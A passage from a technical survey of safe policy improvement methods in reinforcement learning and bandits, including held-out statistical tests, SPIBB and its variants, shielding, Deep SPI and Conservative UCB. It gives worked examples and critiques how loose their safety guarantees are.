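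On mountain car, fewer than 0.6% of the tested policies were wrongly declared safe, compared with the permitted 5%. There were no errors on the other two tasks. These results are encouraging, but they are a weak test of the guarantee. An error can occur only when the candidate's performance is below the floor, and the initial policies left so much room for improvement that most candidates were probably above it. The advertising results also came from only ten trials.

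### Checking after every decision

Daedalus tests a candidate once per batch, whereas the safe exploration algorithm (SEA) from *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) tests its candidate after every decision. SEA is meant for contextual bandit problems such as search, where the query is the context, the ranked list of documents is the action and clicks are the reward.

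At first the existing system handles all queries, while SEA trains a new policy on the resulting records. After each query, SEA compares the new policy's lower confidence bound with the deployed policy's upper bound. If the lower bound is at least as high, the new policy takes over and starts showing rankings that the old one rarely or never showed. Each new policy must beat the one currently in use, whereas Daedalus in its basic form only requires a new policy to stay above the original floor.

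If both bounds are correct, the new policy can't be worse than the deployed one. Each bound fails with probability at most δ, so Jagerman and colleagues conclude that at any given time, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 90% when δ = 0.05. This guarantee applies to a single time rather than a whole run, and some of their experiments lasted ten million rounds. SEA also computes the bounds from the same records that trained the new policy rather than from held-out data, but the inequality behind the bounds assumes the policy was chosen independently of those records. The proof therefore doesn't account for the error that data splitting prevents.

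SEA made no such error in any of the experiments, which covered text classification and document ranking and used simulated rewards and baselines trained on 1% or less of the available data. SEA's exploration also helped it learn. On newsgroup posts, where the baseline classified about 40% correctly, SEA's final policy reached 85%, compared with 83% for a policy trained only on the baseline's records. When the rewards were nearly random, SEA's policy reached 70% and the other policy 53%.

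The ranking experiments with nearly random clicks show that this caution can mean missing improvements. SEA never deployed a new policy on any of the three datasets. This avoided a loss on one dataset, where an ordinary online learner lost an average of 0.014 per query over ten million queries, on a ranking-quality scale from 0 to 1. On the other two, the same learner gained 0.085 and 0.040 per query, while SEA gained essentially nothing.

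The learner probably couldn't find a better policy from such noisy clicks. Wide confidence bounds were not the reason, because Jagerman and colleagues also tried a version that compares plain estimates without bounds, and its totals on these three datasets were the same as SEA's. Across all the experiments, the version without bounds never fell below the baseline either, and it often improved sooner. With accurate rewards on the newsgroup data, it had labelled 1,936 more posts correctly than the baseline after 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,083 more for SEA. In these tasks the bounds slowed learning without preventing any observed harm, but a few well-behaved datasets can't show how often a version without bounds would fail elsewhere.

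### Testing several candidates at once

Using a fifth of the data to choose one candidate is unreliable, and if that candidate fails the test, the procedure returns nothing. Cho, Pop and colleagues keep the same split but let several candidates reach the test. They study threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is above a cut-off.

The test estimates the difference between the candidate and the baseline directly. If the baseline treats people with scores above 70 and the candidate treats those above 60, the policies differ only for people between 60 and 70, so everyone else drops out of the calculation, which removes a lot of noise. The test also accounts for uncertainty about the baseline's own value, which the 2015 method ignores because it takes the performance floor as known. A doubly robust estimator reduces the noise further.

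Testing several cut-offs requires stricter bounds, but the correction can be small. Two nearby cut-offs treat almost the same people, so their tests usually go wrong on the same samples, and the chance that at least one goes wrong is well below 2δ. Cho and colleagues estimate how correlated the tests are and set the bounds so that the chance that any bound is too high is about δ. Their method starts with the cut-off most likely to pass. It then considers cut-offs with larger estimated gains, the most similar first, and adds each one only if all the predicted bounds stay above zero.

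They compared their methods with versions of the 2015 procedure that they had adapted to test differences. On two simulated datasets at a 5% error level, their methods found a policy that passed more than twice as often as the t-test version. On data from a French trial in which unemployed people received either publicly or privately run counselling, the pass rate was 50% higher. The strict version of the 2015 procedure found no improvement on any of the three datasets, even though at least half the possible cut-offs were better than the baseline.

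Their method for a single candidate also more than doubled the pass rate on the simulated datasets, so much of the advantage must come from the better estimates and selection rule. The comparison somewhat favoured their method, because they gave its estimator the correct form of outcome model on the simulated data. Their guarantee also holds only in the limit of a large sample. They tested it under harder conditions than the 2015 experiments by simulating a treatment that was slightly harmful on average at every score, so no cut-off could beat treating nobody. The rate of wrong approvals stayed at the intended level even with moderate sample sizes.

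### Abstaining where the evidence is unclear

Mixing a candidate with the baseline gives the baseline the same weight in every situation. Sawarni and colleagues instead use the baseline only where the data don't clearly favour a treatment, and the learned rule everywhere else.

Suppose the hospital's rule is to give everyone the low dose, and it has test records of 2,000 patients who received a high or low dose at random. About half of them recovered. The high dose raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points for half of the patients and makes no difference on average for the others. A candidate that gives everyone the high dose has a gain of 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.032. The lower bound on its gain is −0.002, so it fails. A candidate that gives the high dose only to the group that benefits has the same gain, but its standard error is about 0.022 because the other patients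 no longer add noise. Its lower bound is 0.013, so it passes.

In reality the hospital doesn't know which patients belong to which group. The method of Sawarni and colleagues finds unclear cases by comparing rules:

1. On half of the training data, find the treatment rule with the highest estimated value, along with all rules whose estimates are nearly as high.
2. For each of these rules, make a version that abstains wherever it disagrees with the top rule.
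3. On the other half of the training data, choose the version with the highest estimated value. An abstention counts as the average result of the two treatments plus a small bonus.
4. Replace every abstention with the baseline's decision.

A larger bonus leads to more abstentions, so the candidate is closer to the baseline. The method repeats these steps with several bonuses and tests the candidates on held-out data, starting with the smallest bonus. It returns the first candidate whose lower bound on the improvement is above zero. With five bonuses, each test has an error limit of 1% to keep the total at 5%.

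The stricter limit raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.645 to 2.326, which in the hospital example would bring the second candidate's lower bound back down to −0.002. The method therefore has to remove enough noise to offset the effect of its extra tests.

Sawarni and colleagues compared the abstaining method with the strict and t-test versions of the 2015 method, and with a simpler method that tests only the policy with the highest estimated value. They used artificial data and varied the noise and the gap between the baseline and the best policy. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, the abstaining method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With 500 records or fewer, the simpler method did better than all the others, perhaps because it has only one test to pass. With 1,000 records or more, the abstaining method found improvements more often than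 any other method, and its accepted policies had the largest average gain.

The method handles only a single choice between two treatments, and it assumes that every kind of patient had a reasonable chance of receiving either one.

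## Keeping to the baseline where data are scarce

The procedures in the previous section test a finished policy on held-out records. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), by Laroche and colleagues, instead limits where the new policy may differ from the baseline. The new policy may change an action's probability only in situations where the records contain enough examples of that action. Because SPIBB doesn't use a held-out test, all the records can go into training.

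### Copying the baseline action by action

SPIBB works on problems with a finite number of states and actions. The user chooses a count threshold, N∧, and the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Estimate a model of the environment from the records, using the observed frequency of each next state and the average observed reward.
2. Count how often each action appears in each state, and mark every state-action pair with fewer than N∧ examples as rare.
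3. Give each rare action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
4. In each state, move all the remaining probability to the common action with the highest estimated value.
5. Recalculate the action values for the new policy in the estimated model, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 4 with a state that has four actions, two of them rare. Suppose the baseline has visited this state 40 times and N∧ is 10:

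| Action | Times seen | Estimated value | Baseline | Unrestricted learner | SPIBB | SPIBB, reductions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (rare) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 8 (rare) | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average estimated value | | | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

An unrestricted learner would always take action 4, based on eight examples. SPIBB keeps the baseline's probabilities for actions 1 and 4 and moves action 2's probability of 0.4 to action 3. In a state where every action is rare, it copies the baseline completely. The last column shows a variant discussed below.

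The algorithm needs the baseline's action probabilities. If nobody recorded them, an analyst can estimate them from how often each action appears in the records, as the experiments in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* did.

### What the safety theorem requires

Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is at least the baseline's value minus ζ, where

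ζ = 4Vmax/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N∧) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ) ) − G.

Vmax is the largest possible size of a return. The factor 1/(1 − γ) accounts for model errors building up over the steps of a run. The square root bounds the model's error for a pair with N∧ examples. The square root includes the number of states S and the number of actions A because the bound must hold for every pair at once, and 2^S because it must hold for every set of next states. G is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. It can't be negative, because SPIBB can choose the baseline itself.

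The threshold N∧ appears in the formula even though some pairs have far fewer examples. The proof handles these pairs by treating a common action and any copied actions that follow it as one long step. Because the baseline generated the records, they contain at least N∧ examples of each long step, including whatever happened during the copied part. The model may be wrong about a single rare action, but it estimates the long step's overall result well. This argument fails if some other policy collected the data.

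The guarantee requires far more data than Laroche and colleagues had in their grid experiments. Their grid has 25 states and four actions, with γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so Vmax is 1. With δ = 0.05, the first part of ζ is about 573/√N∧. If the predicted improvement G is zero, reducing ζ to 0.1 takes about 33 million examples of each common pair. The largest datasets had 10,000 trajectories, or very roughly 200,000 steps in all. With N∧ set to 33 million, every pair would count as rare and SPIBB would return the baseline unchanged.

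The experiments mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20. At N∧ = 10, the first part of ζ is 181. The baseline's value is 0.4 and no policy can score below zero, so a guarantee against losing more than about 181 rules out nothing. The theorem excludes some outcomes only when ζ is below 0.4, which takes about 2 million examples per pair if G is zero. At the thresholds people use, the evidence for SPIBB's safety therefore comes from simulations. The theorem explains why copying the baseline should help and shows that a higher threshold reduces the possible loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy is safe at those thresholds.

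### Guarding against every plausible model

SPIBB grew out of a more direct approach, in which a learner looks for a policy that does well in every model of the environment compatible with the records. A model is compatible if its transition probabilities and rewards lie within a certain distance of the estimates. The distance is larger for state-action pairs with fewer examples.

Standard robust optimisation chooses the policy with the highest value in its worst plausible model. This can be needlessly pessimistic when the aim is only to beat a baseline. Suppose the baseline has value 0.5 and a candidate policy 0.6 in one plausible model, while in the only other plausible model the values are 0.3 and 0.4. The candidate's worst value, 0.4, is below the baseline's best, 0.5, yet the candidate is better by 0.1 in both models.

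Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016) therefore proposed comparing the two policies within the same model. Their objective, called robust baseline regret, is to find the policy π that maximises

the minimum over plausible models M of (value of π in M − value of the baseline in M).

The baseline scores zero on this measure, so the best policy can't have a negative score. If the true environment is in the plausible set, that policy is at least as good as the baseline. But Petrik and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. They proposed an approximate algorithm instead.

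Laroche and colleagues left that algorithm out of their comparison for three reasons. It assumes that the transition probabilities under the baseline are known exactly, which makes it equivalent to the basic method with no protection when the baseline has some chance of taking every action. It was too slow to run often enough to measure rare failures. It also needs a final safety test, which always failed in their experiments. These criticisms come from a rival group, but the repeated test failures fit the calculation above, in which the plausible set contains almost any model because there are so few examples per pair.

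They tested two related methods from the same 2016 work, but left out the final safety test because no policy ever passed it. With standard robust optimisation, the agent learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal. The other method subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions. The theory implies a penalty of about 100/√n on this grid for a state-action pair with n examples, although reaching the goal earns only 1. The penalty that worked best was 0.003/√n. At 0.004/√n the agent avoided the area around the goal, and at 0.002/√n it behaved almost as it did under the basic method.

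SPIBB avoids the search over models by considering only policies whose improvement the data can support. It may miss a better policy that robust baseline regret would find, but it runs about as fast as ordinary policy iteration.

### Relaxing the rule

A policy that copies the baseline exactly keeps taking rare actions that look bad. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower a rare action's probability but never raise it. In the example, this variant drops action 1 and gives its probability to action 3 (last column of the table).

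The variant has no safety theorem, because a few unlucky results could make it abandon a good action. In most of the experiments it was nevertheless safer and better than the strict version, because the actions a competent baseline rarely takes tend to be worse than average. When the researchers collected the grid data with a random policy, an action's rarity no longer suggested that it was worse, and the strict version did slightly better. The strict version may also be preferable when a system will collect more data later, since it keeps trying the rare actions.

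Both versions treat the threshold as a sharp line. In the example, 12 examples of action 3 allow any change to its probability, while eight examples of action 4 allow no increase at all. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this line with a limit on the total change in each state:

Σ e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − π0(a|s)| ≤ ε.

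The sum runs over all the actions in state s, and e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. The limit therefore allows larger changes to the probabilities of well-observed actions than to those of poorly observed ones. Soft-SPIBB uses linear programming to find the best permitted policy. A faster approximate version moves probability from the action that looks worst to the one that offers the largest gain per unit of error, until it reaches the limit.

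Suppose e is 1/√n in the four-action example and ε is 0.2. Soft-SPIBB then gives the four actions probabilities of about 0, 0.21, 0.30 and 0.49, with an average estimated value of 3.3. It more than doubles the probability of action 4, which SPIBB would not increase at all, but still takes that action only about half the time.

Nadjahi and colleagues give two safety theorems. One covers policies whose average advantage over the baseline is non-negative in every state of the estimated model, which is true if the algorithm stops after one round of improvement. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a policy loses at most εVmax/(1 − γ). For the 25-state grid, their error bound would let a policy move 1% of the probability between two actions with about 266 examples of each, while guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1. Moving all the probability would take about 2.7 million examples of each. With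 realistic amounts of data, the guarantee is therefore useful only for very small changes.

The other theorem covers repeated rounds of improvement and needs an extra assumption. For every state and action, if the baseline continues from there, the average error bound at the next step must be at most κ times the current bound, for some constant κ below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, the average bound at the next step can be at most about 5% larger than the current one.

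Ordinary data will often break this assumption. Suppose an action with 100 examples always leads to a state that the agent reaches in no other way, and the baseline chooses between two actions there with equal probability. Each of those actions has about 50 examples, so its error bound is 41% larger. Even where the assumption holds, the theorem is weak. With γ = 0.95 and κ = 1, the loss it allows includes a term of 15,600 × ε × Vmax.

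According to *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Scholl and colleagues identified limitations of Soft-SPIBB in 2022 and proposed solutions. Nadjahi and colleagues had already tested versions that stop after one round, which do not need the extra assumption, and they report that Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB in average performance and safety on a grid task. The weaker theory therefore did not lead to worse behaviour there.

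### Results on simulated tasks

Laroche and colleagues judged each method by its average result and by the mean of its worst 1% of runs. On the grid, that 1% was the 1,000 worst policies for each dataset size.

On the grid, the SPIBB variant that may reduce the probability of rare actions tied with the hand-tuned penalty method for the best average performance, and strict SPIBB was close behind. In the worst 1% of runs, the penalty method sometimes fell below the baseline on small datasets, while the SPIBB variant stayed above it at every size. Strict SPIBB was slightly unsafe only with a low threshold and datasets of ten trajectories. With a threshold of N∧ = 20, both SPIBB versions were more cautious but still came close to the best possible policy on large datasets.

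The comparison also included the 2015 method of testing candidates on held-out records, using the t-test. It was nearly safe but stayed well short of the best policy. The researchers set its failure probability to 0.9 because that gave the best compromise between average and worst results. A bound with 10% confidence gives little assurance of safety, so the near-safe results probably came more from mixing candidates with the baseline than from the test.

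They then generated random problems with 50 states and four actions per state, and varied the quality of the baseline. When the baseline was nine tenths of the way from a random policy to the best one, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. When it was only one tenth of the way, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets and performed worse than the basic method.

The theorem requires data from the baseline, but in practice SPIBB also did well when a random policy had collected the data. It beat the other methods, although it was not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and datasets of 20 trajectories or fewer.

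Counting examples doesn't work when states are continuous, because the same state almost never occurs twice. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues replaced counts with pseudo-counts. Each recorded use of the same action adds between 0 and 1 to the count, and adds more the closer its state is to the current one. They then trained a neural network to predict action values, with a modified target that averaged over rare actions using the baseline's probabilities and took the maximum only over common ones.

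With the changed target, the average result beat the baseline's at every threshold of 1 or more, and the average of the worst 10% of runs did so at thresholds of 8 or more. The method also improved on the baseline when the researchers made the helicopter's movements much noisier. However, the theorem doesn't cover pseudo-counts, and the researchers chose a task where distance between states is a sensible measure of similarity, which it is not for raw images or text.

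In all these experiments, the researchers could run every learned policy in the true environment and see which thresholds were safe. A hospital can't do this, so it would have to choose N∧ from experience with other problems, and it couldn't determine from the theorem or its own records whether 10 is high enough.

### Getting by with less data

Part of the theorem's large data requirement comes from a loose bound, whose 2^S term allows for every possible set of next states. Wienhöft and colleagues (2023) removed this term by rewriting the problem so that each action has only two possible next states. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) gives the resulting formulas. For the 25-state grid with ζ = 0.1, the best of them reduces the required count from 33 million to about 13 million. The saving grows with the size of the problem.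 With 1,000 states and four actions, removing 2^S cuts the requirement by a factor of about 33. But the requirement still grows with 1/ζ² and 1/(1 − γ)², which account for most of the 13 million.

Engelen and colleagues reduce the need for data by using knowledge about the environment. On a frozen lake, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same everywhere. If an analyst knows this, five examples of a move in each of 40 places can count as 200 examples of the same random event. The analyst only needs to know which probabilities are equal, not what they are. SPIBB then uses the pooled counts and estimates, and its safety theorem still applies.

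Before looking at any data, they also remove some actions that no optimal policy would take. For each action, they calculate the best result the agent could get if every random event went its way. For each state, they calculate the value the agent could secure even if every random event went against it. They remove an action if its best result is below the value the agent could secure in that state. In one of their examples, the agent can secure a value of 0, while the best result of one action is about −182. The calculation requires knowing which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

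A more exact version of this check was impractical. On the grid, one solver took six hours to determine that it could not remove a single state-action pair, and another stopped without a result after 12 hours.

The researchers tested pooling and removal on five simulated tasks with 1,024 random datasets of each size, mostly with N∧ = 200. On several tasks, each technique let SPIBB reach the same performance with about a hundredth of the data. On a taxi-driving task, the only one where both applied, combining them reduced the data needed the most.

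With pooling, the worst runs on three tasks fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB, because one wrong estimate affected many state-action pairs at once. In a rock-paper-scissors game, raising N∧ to 1,000 reduced these losses, and pooling still reduced the amount of data needed.

Engelen and colleagues note that every loss stayed within the permitted ζ. But with δ = 0.05, ζ was about 2,895 in the taxi task. In the 20-round rock-paper-scissors game, it was 41 with N∧ = 200 and 19 with N∧ = 1,000. By their formula, a threshold of 200 with a discount factor of 0.9 or higher gives a ζ larger than the biggest possible difference between any two policies in a problem of this kind, so staying within ζ is no evidence of safety.

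### Shielding the baseline

SPIBB copies the baseline's rare actions even if they are dangerous. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a "shield", a filter that blocks actions with too high a risk of reaching an unsafe state. Earlier shields relied on a known model of the risks, while this one uses a model estimated from the recorded data. The user specifies the unsafe states, the target states and which transitions are possible.

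The method first uses Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around each estimated transition probability. It then assumes the worst probabilities within those intervals and calculates, for each action, the chance that the agent will enter an unsafe state before reaching a target or never reach one. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action. If the chance of failure is too high, the shield blocks the action and divides that action's baseline probability equally among the permitted ones. SPIBB then runs as usual, with this shielded policy as its baseline.

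With high probability, every permitted action leaves a sufficiently safe way to continue, but the policy doesn't have to take it. Suppose the limit on the risk of failure is 20%, and an agent can collect a reward by standing near a waterfall, with a 10% chance of falling in at each step. Each step is permitted, because the agent could walk away safely afterwards. If it stays for ten steps, its chance of falling in is 65%. The guarantee limits the risk of each choice, assuming safe behaviour from then on, but not the total risk of a run.

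The experiments covered four tasks with 26 to about 118,000 states, with each test repeated 1,000 times. Shielding helped most with small datasets, while shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well with large ones. In a simplified Pac-Man game, the largest task, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but failed to reach the goal.

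Part of this advantage probably comes from the user-supplied list of unsafe states and map of possible transitions, which ordinary SPIBB did not have. In the randomly generated task, the intervals extend about 0.98 on either side of an estimate based on five examples, and about 0.22 with 100 examples. When data are scarce, the intervals exclude almost nothing, so the shield must depend mainly on the list and the map.

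The shield also becomes more permissive as data accumulate, because narrower intervals make the worst case less severe and more actions pass the same limit. In some tasks, this made the shielded baseline perform worse on larger datasets, so a limit that suits a small dataset may be too loose for a large one.

### Learned world models

Count-based methods do not work for an agent that observes the world through camera images, because it would need many examples of every action in every possible image. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) replaces the counts with the average prediction error of a learned "world model". A neural network compresses each image into a short description, and the world model predicts rewards and the next description. Unlike SPIBB, the method learns online, and each new policy must improve on the previous one rather than on a fixed baseline.

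The average error can be small even when errors are large in states the current policy rarely visits, and a new policy might go directly to one of those states. Each policy must therefore stay close to the previous one, as in conservative policy iteration. For every action in every state, the ratio of the new probability to the old one must stay below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, no probability can grow by more than about 5% of its current value in one update.

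Under this limit, the real improvement is at least the improvement predicted by the world model minus an error term. That term grows with the model's average prediction errors, which the agent can measure on data from its current policy, and with the average length of a run. It also contains the factor

1/(1/D − γ),

where D is the largest probability ratio. With γ = 0.95, this factor is 20 if the policy doesn't change and about 87 if one probability grows by 4%. Larger changes therefore require a much more accurate model.

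The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, doesn't strictly enforce the limit, because that is difficult with neural networks. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that removes the incentive to exceed a set ratio but can't guarantee that the policy stays within it. DeepSPI includes the world model's errors in the same objective, so that updates to the image descriptions don't push the policy too far either.

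A small maze shows why the descriptions matter. The agent ends up in one of two similar corridors, one common and one rare. Moving up at the end earns a large reward in the common corridor but brings a huge loss in the rare one. PPO learned the same description for both places, so it could do no better than play safe in both, for a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI learned to tell them apart and earned about 8.

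Across 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO and than a version of PPO that learned a world model without restricting the resulting policy changes. Delgrange and colleagues also trained policies entirely on trajectories generated by the world model, the situation their theorem describes most directly. These policies learned sensible behaviour in several games, but their median score was lower than those of the methods that learned from real experience.

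## Conservative bandits and the exploration budget

SPIBB and the held-out tests use existing records, but a conservative bandit algorithm has to collect its own, and every trial of an unproven option can lose reward. Wu and colleagues showed how to cover these losses with reward earned above a required minimum. In their Zonlex example, the company must earn at least 90% of what its usual website would have earned, so it can safely experiment only with revenue above that amount. Each round on the usual website adds a little to this surplus.

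### What an experiment costs

The exploration budget after t rounds is

budget = total expected reward of the arms played up to round t − (1 − α) · μ0 · t,

and the constraint holds as long as the budget is never negative. Playing the baseline adds μ0 − (1 − α)μ0 = αμ0. Playing an arm with mean reward μ changes the budget by μ − (1 − α)μ0.

With μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the minimum is 0.45 per round, and each baseline play adds 0.05 to the budget. An arm with mean 0.6 adds 0.15, and an arm with mean 0.4 subtracts 0.05. An arm with mean 0 subtracts 0.45, which uses up the surplus from nine baseline plays. An arm with mean 0.47 is worse than the baseline but still adds to the budget.

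The permitted loss grows with time. Over 10,000 rounds, Zonlex may lose 500 units of reward. With α = 0.0001, it could lose only half a unit, which leaves almost no room to explore.

### Saving up first

Zonlex plans five years ahead, so it could run its usual website until it has saved enough to cover anything an ordinary bandit algorithm might lose in the remaining time, and then switch to that algorithm. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst. If the algorithm's regret over the whole period is at most R, the saving phase must last until αμ0 · t ≥ R, which takes R/(αμ0) rounds, or 20R in the example.

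For an ordinary algorithm with K alternatives and n rounds, R is roughly √(Kn), ignoring constants and logarithms. With four alternatives and 10,000 rounds, R is 200, so the saving phase takes 4,000 rounds. With a million rounds, it takes 40,000. If the baseline is much worse than the best arm, each of these rounds loses reward. BudgetFirst's worst-case regret is therefore about 1/(αμ0) times the ordinary algorithm's.

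BudgetFirst also saves more than it needs. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it sets aside enough for the whole period, although a good learner soon starts to earn more than the minimum. Suppose the learner's regret after m rounds of exploration is at most c√m. Its reward can then fall short of the minimum by at most

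c√m − m(Δ0 + αμ0),

where Δ0 is the baseline gap. This shortfall is never more than c²/(4(Δ0 + αμ0)), however long the learner runs. With c = √K = 2 and Δ0 = 0.1, it is at most 6.7, which takes about 133 baseline plays to save instead of 4,000. But the calculation requires knowing the gap between the baseline and the best arm, and a company that knew this would already know how much it could gain.

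### Conservative UCB

Conservative UCB mixes saving and exploring. In every round it takes these steps:

1. For each alternative arm, compute an upper and a lower confidence bound on its mean reward. The lower bound is never below 0, because mean rewards can't be negative. For the baseline, use the known value μ0 for both.
2. Pick the arm with the highest upper bound, as ordinary UCB does.
3. Compute a lower bound on the budget if this arm is played. To do this, add up the current lower bounds of all the arms played so far, add the lower bound of the arm just picked, and subtract (1 − α) · μ0 · t.
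4. If the result is zero or more, play the arm. Otherwise play the baseline.

The simplest version sets the confidence bounds at the observed average plus or minus

√( 2 ln(Ks³/δ) / s ),

where s is the number of times the algorithm has tried the arm. This width suits "unit noise", meaning that rewards vary around their mean no more wildly than a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The K and s³ allow for every arm and every number of trials, so that all the bounds hold together with high probability.

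If the baseline has the highest upper bound in step 2 and the bounds are correct, the baseline is the best arm. The algorithm then plays it in every later round and incurs no further regret.

Step 4 could instead fall back on the arm with the highest lower bound, which may be an alternative that has already proved better than the baseline. Wu and colleagues recommend this in practice but argue that it improves the regret by at most a constant factor.

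### A worked example

Suppose again that μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, with a single alternative arm of mean 0.6, unit noise and δ = 0.01. The alternative is untried, so its upper bound is infinite and its lower bound is 0. In round 1 the algorithm picks it, calculates a budget of −0.45, and plays the baseline instead. The same happens through round 9. In round 10, the total reward from the nine baseline plays is 4.5, exactly the minimum for ten rounds, so the algorithm can try the alternative even if its reward is 0.

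The width after that one trial is 3.03, so the lower bound stays at 0 and the next trial requires nine more baseline plays. If the observed average is 0.6, the lower bound rises above 0 only when the width drops below 0.6. This takes 103 trials and the 927 baseline plays they require, so it happens in round 1,030.

By that point the true budget is 61.8, because every trial of the better arm has added to it, but the calculated budget is about zero. The algorithm could have played the alternative from the start without breaking the constraint, but it could not verify this. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues simulated a version that could check the constraint exactly, and its regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's.

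After round 1,030 the algorithm explores faster, because step 3 applies the current lower bound to all earlier trials. After 200 trials the lower bound is 0.147, so each of them counts as 0.147, including those that counted as 0 when they took place. After about 675 trials and 1,590 baseline plays, each new trial raises the value of the earlier ones by enough to offset its own shortfall against the baseline, and the algorithm plays only the alternative from then on. If it had valued each trial at the lower bound that held when the trial took place, it would have needed about 4,900 baseline plays.

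The result depends heavily on the width of the confidence bounds. If rewards always lie between 0 and 1, as clicks do, Hoeffding's inequality allows half the width. Wu and colleagues also give a refined formula for unit noise that replaces the s³ term with one that grows extremely slowly with the number of trials. The table applies each version to the same example, assuming the observed average is always 0.6.

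| Confidence width | Trials until the lower bound exceeds 0 | Baseline plays by then | Baseline plays in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, unit noise | 103 | 927 | about 1,590 |
| Simple, rewards from 0 to 1 | 19 | 171 | about 320 |
| Refined, unit noise | 29 | 261 | about 360 |

Each baseline play loses 0.1 compared with the better arm, so the total loss is 159 with the simple width and 36 with the refined one. A conference reviewer of Wu and colleagues' paper found the refined formula "a little magical" and asked for a proof, but the published version only refers to a more careful analysis.

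These delays matter little if a round is one visitor to a busy website, but if a round is a day, the first 1,030 rounds take nearly three of Zonlex's five years.

### The regret theorem

Let Δi be the difference in mean reward between the best arm and arm i, and let L = 2 ln(Kn³/δ). Wu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB meets the constraint in every round and its regret after n rounds is at most

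Σ (4L/Δi + Δi) + 2(K + 1)Δ0/(αμ0) + 6L/(αμ0) × Σ Δ0/max(Δi, Δ0 − Δi).

The first sum covers the alternatives that are worse than the best arm and is the usual regret from exploring with UCB. The other two terms are the regret from playing the baseline, and the last sum covers all K alternatives.

The proof assumes that every confidence bound is correct. The calculated budget is then never higher than the true one, so the constraint holds. As with ordinary UCB, the algorithm plays an inferior arm i at most 4L/Δi² + 1 times, which gives the first sum.

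It remains to count the baseline plays. Consider the last round in which the algorithm played the baseline. The budget check must have failed in that round. Let T0 be the number of earlier baseline plays and Ti the number of earlier trials of arm i. The failed check then implies that

αμ0 · T0 < (1 − α)μ0 + Σ Ti × ((1 − α)μ0 − lower bound of arm i).

The left-hand side is what the baseline plays added to the budget. The sum on the right is the most that the alternatives could have taken from it. Each lower bound is at least μi − 2√(L/Ti), so arm i contributes at most

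Ti × ((1 − α)μ0 − μi) + 2√(L · Ti).

If the arm's mean is below the minimum, the limit on Ti also limits this amount. If its mean is above the minimum, the first term is negative and eventually outweighs the square root, so the amount stays bounded. In both cases, it is at most a small multiple of L/max(Δi, Δ0 − Δi), plus a constant. Dividing by αμ0 gives a bound on the number of baseline plays, and multiplying that by Δ0 bounds the regret from those plays.

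The last step of the published proof subtracts the width once, but it should subtract it twice because the observed average may itself be too low. Correcting this raises the 6 in the theorem to about 8 and does not change the form of the result.

In the worst case, the regret is on the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ0).

The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB. The second is the extra regret due to the constraint, and it grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In BudgetFirst's regret, 1/(αμ0) multiplies a term that grows like √n. The same paper proves that no algorithm can do much better than Conservative UCB in the worst case.

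The conservative constraint adds less regret when the baseline is nearly optimal, because the learner loses little by playing the baseline while it builds up its exploration budget. Yang and colleagues tightened the second term to KΔ0/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)), ignoring logarithmic factors. In the running example, where the baseline gap Δ0 is 0.1, this is two thirds of K/(αμ0). With a gap of 0.01, it would be one sixth of K/(αμ0).

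The theorem describes how regret grows, but its bound is too loose to predict the regret over realistic periods. For the five arms in the simulations below, with 10,000 rounds and α = 0.1, the bound is about 6,500 even with the refined width, while always playing the baseline would give a regret of only 1,000.

### When the baseline's value is unknown

If nobody knows μ0, the algorithm estimates it with confidence bounds as well. The budget calculation has to allow for the possibility that the baseline is better than it looks, since that would raise the minimum. The lower bound on the budget becomes

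(sum of the lower bounds for all trials of alternatives, including the next one) + (T0 − (1 − α)t) × (upper bound on μ0).

The expression T0 − (1 − α)t is the number of baseline plays minus 90% of the rounds so far. If the algorithm has played the baseline in at least 90% of rounds, the constraint holds whatever μ0 is. The first trial therefore still takes place in round 10, and the early pattern is still nine baseline plays per trial.

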